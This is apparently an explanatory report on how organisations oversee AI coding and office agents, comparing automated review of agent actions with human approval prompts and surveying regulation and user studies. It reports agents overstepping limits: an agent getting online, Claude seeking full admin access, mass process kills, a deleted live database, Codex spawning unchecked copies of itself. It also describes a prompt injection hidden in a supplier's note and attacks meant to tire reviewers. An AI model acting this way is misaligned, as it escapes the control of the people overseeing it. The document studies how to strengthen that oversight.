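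OpenAI has the fastest stopping system that a developer has described in public. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to pause or stop its job. If the system goes down, it is designed to stop the output as well, so that a fault doesn't leave models running with no way to halt them. It covers OpenAI's research, including agents in training and testing, but not agents at other companies.

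The 35 seconds start only after people make the decision, which may take them far longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's staff acknowledged an alert about an agent within three minutes but took about two and a half hours to stop the agent by hand.

An organisation can shorten the delay by stopping the agent by default when nobody decides. Under a rule that OpenAI introduced in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If they can't, the company halts the flagged process, and a person has to justify letting the agent continue. When an alert goes unanswered, the company loses some computing time, but the agent isn't left running. The September delay shows that an organisation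 also needs systems that reliably carry out such a rule.

Most companies have simple ways to stop an agent, such as ending its session, withdrawing its credentials or cutting its network access. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running the stopping mechanism on separate infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with. The response can also be gradual. IBM's proposed "containment ladder" first slows the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

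Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done, and it can leave a task half finished. If a user interrupts an agent that is deleting 14 branches, nine may be gone and five still there. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse a whole group at once. That would work for file edits and many database changes, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

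### What Singapore's framework asks

Governments disagree about how much of the oversight a person has to do. In January 2026 Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. In May IMDA added case studies and further advice, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

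Under the framework, organisations should set checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. Bengio and colleagues list four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users have set themselves. Approval by an automated reviewer wouldn't be enough at these points, because a person is meant to decide. Elsewhere the organisation can let agents proceed. It also chooses where to put the checkpoints, so it has a good deal of freedom to decide what counts as high-stakes. Regular audits should test whether the human oversight works.

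Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. But according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them. A shop in Singapore that lets an automated reviewer approve a wrongful payment is therefore still accountable for it, though it might have a claim against the supplier, depending on the contract.

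### What NIST asks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is also voluntary and requires less human involvement. Under it, an organisation should define and document how people oversee its AI systems, assign the roles, and have a way to override or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The framework doesn't require a person to approve any particular action. An organisation could use an automated reviewer for all its permission prompts and still follow the framework, if it had assessed the risk and made someone responsible for the result. The framework creates no legal liability, so other laws determine who is liable for a mistake.

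NIST wrote that framework before agents were common, and its work on agents is at an earlier stage. In 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre began work on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. It also plans security controls for AI systems, including those in which several agents work together.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies how to secure agents. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both warned about approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. All three companies sell agents, so they have an interest in rules that require fewer approvals.

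### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. An agent that tidies code or refunds duplicate payments would normally fall outside this category.

Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider, the company that supplies a system, designs it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but it does explicitly require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

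Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities.

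An employer could probably use an automated reviewer to check a hiring agent's individual tool calls, but the reviewer couldn't replace the human overseers required by Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The employer would still be responsible for whether those people could oversee the agent in practice, and one person with a stop button and two thousand applications a day might not meet that standard. Under Article 25, an employer that sets up a general-purpose agent to sift applications can also legally become the provider, which carries heavier duties.

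These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

| | Binding? | Must a person decide? | Who is answerable if an automated reviewer decides? |
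|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, at checkpoints the organisation sets | The organisation, under existing law |
| NIST's framework | No | No, though the organisation must define its oversight | Whoever other law makes liable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally no, but people must be able to intervene and stop the system | The provider for its design, the deployer for its use and oversight |

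### What organisations do in practice

Good figures on how organisations oversee agents are scarce. AWS's 154 interviews offer examples but no estimate of how common each arrangement is. Markovic reports that only 24% of the European businesses surveyed for AWS by the research firm Strand Partners had a documented approach to responsible AI use. The survey covered AI in general, and a written policy doesn't show that anyone follows it. Still, a company with no policy is unlikely to have risk tiers or named owners for its agents.

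*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products rather than the organisations that use them. It documents 30 prominent agents, mainly from public information. Of the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy, only 4 had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. For some autonomous products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run. Such controls may exist, but a buyer who relies on public documents can't plan around them.

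The most detailed evidence of what users do comes from Anthropic's records. In its study of agent autonomy, about 73% of sampled tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The estimates from this sample are rough, and "involved" can mean much less than approving the action.

Anthropic also found that oversight changes as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in. The figures don't show whether those interruptions came before or after any damage.

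## The case for replacing most human approvals with automated review

Experienced users of Claude Code already let more than 40% of their sessions run without approving each action. Anthropic and OpenAI think these users are right to want fewer prompts, but that they need a better substitute than no checks at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Permission prompts interrupt work, and nearly all of them concern harmless actions.
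2. People respond by approving out of habit, writing rules that allow too much, or switching the checks off.
3. An automated reviewer stops at least as many dangerous actions as a typical user who treats prompts this way.
4. Organisations can therefore let agents work for longer, and give them to more people, without adding risk.

Both companies sell the agents in question, and Anthropic charges many business customers by the token, so it earns more when agents run for longer. But both companies hold records that outsiders can't collect of how people answer approval prompts, and most of the evidence for the argument comes from those records.

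### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. The company thinks many users are clicking by reflex, since a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual actions.

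A high approval rate isn't much evidence of careless review, because a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of requests. The fact that people reject plans more often than commands is stronger evidence, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may simply prefer a different approach, which would rarely lead them to refuse a safe command.

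The evidence that people avoid prompts is stronger. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks already off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a general programming language such as Python, which has much the same effect. If these are percentages of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

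The 62% figure mixes mild and serious behaviour. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" for the command that runs a project's tests is being sensible. Some of the sessions without checks may also have run on an isolated machine, the only place where Anthropic considers skipping them acceptable. Even so, a quarter of sessions is a lot. A company that believes its programmers approve each action should probably look at their settings.

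OpenAI has seen the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that people switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand because of "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

A sandbox also reduces the number of approval prompts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take too much upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI relies on sandboxes far more heavily than Anthropic does.

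### Better than which reviewer?

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who were skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. It intended the mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the time. By August, Anthropic was making a stronger claim, that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

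It needed the bolder claim because the new default mainly moved people who had never chosen a mode and were therefore still answering prompts. People who had configured Claude Code to skip checks kept that configuration, although Anthropic asks many of them once whether they want to switch. Some of the people who were moved were presumably reading the prompts, and for them the comparison with no checks at all is irrelevant.

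The best reply is that a default has to suit both careful and careless users. If most people approve commands without reading them, automated review makes users safer overall, even if it protects a few attentive people less well, and those people can switch back to manual approval. This argument holds only if the automated reviewer is better than the typical user. Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the reviewer blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did. A later section examines this experiment.

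Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.
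- When someone asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control of the account.

A tired person might well have approved the third action, since the only clue to the problem was what the role allowed. But Anthropic picked these examples, and they don't show what a person would have done in the reviewer's place.

### Longer runs

An agent that needs human approval can work only while someone is there to give it. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have caused one interruption every 14 actions, compared with one every 3,300 or so under Auto-review. If an agent took one action every ten seconds, it would stop for approval about every two minutes under manual approval. Under Auto-review it would stop about every nine hours, which is long enough that it could work through the night unattended.

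A person who runs four agents in parallel with manual approval gets four times as many prompts as with one, and has to remember what each agent was doing. Trębacz and colleagues write, "A personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes."

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building a substitute for auto mode before it came out, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived, and now typically runs three or four sessions at once. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning.

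Nuro uses these overnight agents to improve scores on its tests of self-driving software. They suit this work because an agent can tell from the score whether its last change helped. An agent answering customer complaints has no such score, and could repeat the same error all night.

People at these companies still review the finished work. Anthropic reports that at Adobe, an agent builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review the proposed changes. Defenders of automated review would have people judge results like these instead of individual commands, which people seem to judge badly. This works for code and web pages, but reviewing the result comes too late when an agent has already sent an email.

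Auto mode changes the agent's behaviour as well as how its actions are reviewed. In this mode, Anthropic steers Claude to continue rather than pause to clarify the request, unless the user's prompt explicitly calls for questions. Fewer questions make long runs possible. But Ji and colleagues found that agents often act on the wrong thing when a request is vague. Asking a question is the easiest way to prevent that.

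### More users

The argument also applies to people who can't judge a command at all. A salesperson who sees a prompt with a line of shell code has little choice but to approve it or give up, so the prompt offers almost no protection. If an automated reviewer can judge the command instead, the salesperson can use an agent reasonably safely without a programmer's knowledge.

This matters commercially, because most office workers aren't programmers. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the vast majority of use of Cowork, its agent for general office work, is outside engineering teams. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. It connected the agent to its sales, customer support and company data systems, and encourages staff to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work, Vorwerck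 reports. Garner has since made auto mode the default for all of them.

In the long term, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents that organisations can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees". They say this isn't possible yet and that Auto-review is a compromise, though they joke that the "far future" might arrive as soon as late 2026.

The case for replacing non-programmers' approvals with automated review is strongest when the command itself is dangerous, such as a script that would send a password file to a stranger. It is weaker when the risk lies in the business decision. A salesperson may not understand the command that updates a customer's record, but probably knows better than any reviewer whether the customer has agreed to the new price. A prompt in ordinary language, such as "change this customer's price from $400 to $340?", would let the salesperson use that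 knowledge. Some prompts are useless to non-programmers because of how developers write them, and rewriting those prompts is an alternative to automated review.

### Adoption and output

Both companies report large reductions in interruptions. Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of the product, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. These figures can't be used to rank the two systems, because OpenAI counts only stops for approval in its own internal use, while Anthropic measures the time between interruptions across a much more varied group of users.

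People also seem to like automated review. By the end of April, about a week after OpenAI released Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues reported that it accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. A few staff with very long sessions could account for much of that share, because it measures tokens rather than people.

The main figure for output comes from Anthropic, which reports that Team and Enterprise users who had adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review and merging).

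This doesn't prove that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic published the figure a week before auto mode became anyone's default, so the users or their administrators had chosen it. People who adopt a new feature early tend to be heavy users, who ship more code anyway. Someone may also turn on auto mode because they have just started a project that suits agents. Pull requests are also a rough measure of output, since an agent can split one change into three pull requests, each of which takes up a colleague's time.

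The default changed for individual and Team customers about six weeks before it changed for Enterprise customers, so Anthropic could produce better evidence by comparing how each group's output changed over those weeks. Assigning the default at random would be better still. The cause of the drop in interruptions is much less doubtful, since automated review removes prompts.

Customer stories are weaker evidence. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included at least one refusal by the reviewer. Anthropic takes this to mean that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But without knowing how many of the refused actions were harmful, Gusto can't tell whether the reviewer is useful or too strict.

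### From preview to default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default setting in about five months. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it and advised users to keep running it in isolated environments. In June, Anthropic (2026) made it available through other companies' cloud services, and by late September its release notes recorded the change to default for every type of customer.

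| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for Team customers, who have to turn it on |
| 1–5 June | Optional on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| 10 July | Generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default for interactive sessions on outside cloud services |
| 28 September | Default for interactive sessions on every plan, including Enterprise |
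| Late October | Start of the rollout as default in most other Claude apps, on individual and Team plans |

Enterprise customers therefore now get automated review, called auto mode, by default when their programmers open Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

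In Cowork, by contrast, Anthropic still starts new tasks for Enterprise customers in "Manually approve", except in the side panel of the Chrome browser. So at a large company, a programmer may get automated review by default while an accountant gets approval prompts. This is the opposite of what the argument about expertise implies, although it may only reflect Anthropic's caution with its largest customers.

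Anthropic has also reversed one extension of the default. On 29 September it made auto mode the starting point for some scripted sessions, in which Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, but on 16 October it returned them to manual mode. Script authors who want automated review now have to select it. In manual mode, with nobody present to give approval, Claude Code refuses any action that needs it unless the organisation has arranged for the action in advance.

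OpenAI has been more cautious about defaults. In Codex, the user is the default reviewer and Auto-review is optional. In *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, OpenAI advises people to begin most tasks in the mode that asks for their approval. OpenAI and Anthropic make much the same case for automated review, but only Anthropic has made it the default for most customers.

### Where the companies still want a person

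Neither company says automated review is enough for everything. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still tells people in its documentation not to use it in place of review on sensitive operations. OpenAI says Auto-review should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them.

Customers who praise auto mode make similar exceptions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of it when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Zhou approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He also says that letting everyone build their own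 workflows would be very dangerous without records of what the agents were doing.

These exceptions are sensible, but they rely on the user to recognise when a session has become high-stakes, and people who are too busy or tired to judge individual commands may miss that too. Kunsman knows in advance when he will be working on live systems. At PocketOS, however, the agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the live database, so a user following the advice would have had no reason to switch modes.

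Magnussen's approach is safer because he made the decision once, beforehand. Organisations can also decide in advance by setting fixed rules that require a person's approval for particular actions. Claude Code still shows these approval prompts in auto mode, and they would be few enough that people might read them. The strongest case for automated review probably includes such rules, so that a person decides a handful of serious questions and the automated reviewer handles the rest.

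### What the argument takes for granted

Even if an automated reviewer catches more dangerous actions than a typical user, concluding that agents can safely do more requires three further premises. Neither company states them, and a later section tests them.

The case for automated review depends, among other things, on agent use not growing by a larger factor than the miss rate falls. The number of dangerous actions that get through is the number attempted multiplied by the miss rate. Suppose people miss half of all dangerous actions and the automated reviewer misses a tenth. If agents attempt 20 under manual approval, 10 get through. If automated review leads the organisation to use agents five times as much, they attempt 100, and again 10 get through. If use grows further, the organisation has more accidents than before, even though each action is safer. It might reasonably accept this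 in return for the extra work the agents do, but it shouldn't claim that the change added no risk.

Misses also have to be reasonably independent. Ten programmers answering prompts will make different mistakes, and one may notice what the others overlooked. An automated reviewer uses the same model and much the same instructions in every session, so if it wrongly treats a vague request as permission for one kind of deletion, it may do so for every team in the company on the same day. Its average miss rate can be low even if it misses one kind of action nearly every time.

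Finally, the organisation has to be able to repair the damage. Version control allows this for the project files that auto mode lets agents edit without review, though a programmer may still lose a night's work to a bad edit. The organisation can't undo the damage if an agent sends customers' medical records to the wrong address.

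## The case for repairing human oversight

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people approve agents' actions carelessly, but they blame the way developers and employers have set up the job. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the more people rely on an agent, the less they know about the task they are supposed to judge. They would redesign the job before handing it to a model.

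The paper argues from other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Much of that research concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy, or automation that long predates AI agents.

### The irony of automation

The central idea comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper describes what happens to the operators of industrial plants once machines take over the routine work. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Ironically, the remaining job is harder than the old one. Skills fade without practice, yet the operator has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive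 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what was going on, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Monitoring the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

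The same thing could happen to someone who approves an agent's actions. A programmer who tidies code branches by hand learns which ones colleagues are still using. After leaving this chore to an agent for a year, the programmer may recognise only a few of the fourteen branch names in an approval prompt. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Programmers who have always worked with agents may similarly lack the skills that come from doing the work by hand.

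Her point about lost knowledge probably applies to agents better than her point about attention. The half-hour limit applies to someone watching for a rare event, whereas a permission prompt stops the work until someone answers it. The approver's problem is more likely to be habit. There is little evidence so far, though, that overseeing agents erodes skill. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Mitchell and colleagues cite those interviews for the finding that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", but interviews can't show whether the developers' skills had declined.

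Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's machines didn't pose. Developers may train models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful review even rarer. The paper presents this as a potential risk, not an observed one.

### What a prompt shows

Paying closer attention helps only if the prompt contains the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of them someone had suffered harm, and the others described working attacks or flaws with no known victim. The researchers labelled 100 reports by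 hand, had an agent label all 290, and checked its work.

They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but gave no useful indication of what it would do to the user's files. (A few reports involved both problems.) For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which users can't learn from the prompt however carefully they read it.

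Uninformative prompts played a part in roughly a tenth of the reports, and automatic approval in far more. Zhong and colleagues think the two are connected, because people who get many uninformative prompts are likely to switch them off. We can't tell from the reports how often prompts fail, since people rarely file a report when a prompt has worked.

A better prompt for the branch clean-up might read: "This will delete 14 branches from the shared server. A colleague made the last change to one of them. You may not be able to restore it." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. It also recommends letting people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one command for deleting the branches may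 propose another.

Sometimes even a full description of the action isn't enough for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Later the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

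Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that focuses on the consequence. It shows the user's original restriction, quoted directly, the steps that produced the file, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The person still has to decide whether that breaks the restriction. In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

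| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

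Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it differently is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the new prompt than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

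The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each prompt. More seriously, half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay suspicious. At work nearly every request is harmless, so people may learn to click through a well-designed prompt just as they do a bad one.

Hossain and colleagues also tested what happened when the software behind the prompt blocked actions itself. In 120 attacks on an agent running a small model, the number that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6, while the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. This weakens the case for human approval, because software that can work out a consequence well enough to explain it to a person can often stop the action without that person's approval. Hossain and colleagues would send people the cases where the software lacks the evidence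 to decide. That seems a better use of people's time, but it leaves most of the reviewing to software.

### Pauses and better displays

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments. An agent could ask the user to record their own decision before showing its recommendation, or ask "what evidence would change your mind?" It could also offer several courses of action, so the user has to choose between them rather than click yes.

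In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that pauses like these made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, though people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. The results for agents' plans are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

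The people asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper recommends that kind of question. But they did significantly better only than the people asked "what if?", and after correction for the number of comparisons, no type of question reliably beat having none. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those asked about assumptions were less accurate than those asked nothing. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a developer who chose questions by user preference could easily pick the wrong type.

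Displays that help people understand what an agent has done have a similar record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that works in a web browser. With the existing display, people missed small errors that mattered. One participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket, and believed it even though the basket held two.

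The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a display that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm, since they may check less next time.

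People can also work hard at oversight and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, but they never gathered the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. They needed to know which check to run, and they wouldn't have learned that from a pause alone.

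Attackers could exploit better displays too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Summaries should therefore come from software that records what the agent did, as in Hossain and colleagues' design, not from the agent's own account.

### What employers could change

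No interface can stop someone from getting tired, so Mitchell and colleagues also list changes for employers to make. Most of these come from other jobs in which people monitor machines.

| Measure | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Keep attention from fading in long sessions | Research on vigilance |
| Rotation between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Prevent fatigue and passive approval | Research on people monitoring automated systems |
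| Shifts for long or high-stakes jobs | Let reviewers rest | Limits on airline crews' hours |
| Regular work without AI | Keep up the skills that review needs | Research on automation and skill loss |
| Planted errors | Reveal when a reviewer has stopped looking | Airport baggage screening |
| A reviewer who doesn't gain from approval | Remove a motive to say yes | Argument about incentives |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise | Detect declining scrutiny | New proposal |

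The case for regular unaided work goes back to Bainbridge, who suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. A company that adopts agents to save staff time may dislike this advice, because employees who spend an afternoon each week doing the agent's job use up part of the time saved.

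Assigning a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the agent's work would make more difference. A programmer who approves their own agent's commands wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it. A colleague with no stake in the deadline has less reason to approve commands carelessly, but will also know less about the task and may take longer. A separate reviewer is probably worthwhile for a change to a live database, but not for each of the hundreds of commands an agent may run in a day.

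Planted errors measure oversight directly. An employer could add a request to delete a colleague's branch to a programmer's approval prompts, without letting the command run, and see whether the programmer refuses it. If the programmer misses several such requests, the employer could offer a break or more training. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. But people seem to trust agents too readily, so a little less trust might be welcome. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, however, that tracking reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff, who might then learn to spot the tests instead of requests that are actually dangerous.

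### Fewer and larger decisions

The main objection is that no interface lets a person keep up with thousands of actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed approval. The median response time with Hossain and colleagues' new prompt was 33 seconds, and at that rate answering those requests would take more than six and a half hours. Many people would presumably have shared that work, but anyone running several agents at once would have little time for anything else.

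Bainbridge made much the same objection in 1983, writing that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the person can't check each one as it happens. They can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and even that is doubtful if the computer is there because human judgement wasn't good enough.

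Mitchell and colleagues argue that employers should treat expert attention as scarce, let agents act freely within set limits, and have people review related changes together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, shows the user which files have changed, and applies the changes only if the user accepts them. It asks in advance about sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agents used the system to notice and undo the damage. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so a person would have had to spot it in the final review. The method also can't hold back an action in someone else's system, such as a payment.

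People can also approve a whole plan before the work starts, which is a larger decision than approving a single action. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. That doesn't prove they judge plans more carefully, since most commands are harmless and people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

People may also be more likely to ask for a plan when a task is large or unclear, and such plans would need more correction however carefully people read them. The 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users accepted. A better test would put the same mistake in a plan for one group and in a command for another, then compare how many people in each group caught it.

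Experiments with plans give some reason for doubt. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip, before the agent carried it out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary of the result, involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but people may be no better at judging a newer model's plans. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, though the agent may act differently.

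Another way to make fewer decisions is to set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. In a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant.

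People who set rules got fewer prompts than people who judged every action, about 11 instead of 18, but they also blocked fewer of the actions that went too far, about 40% compared with 60%. After adjustment the gap was 20.1 percentage points. The rules rarely caused the misses. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules had made them feel that they had already made the important decisions, but the study can't show whether this happened.

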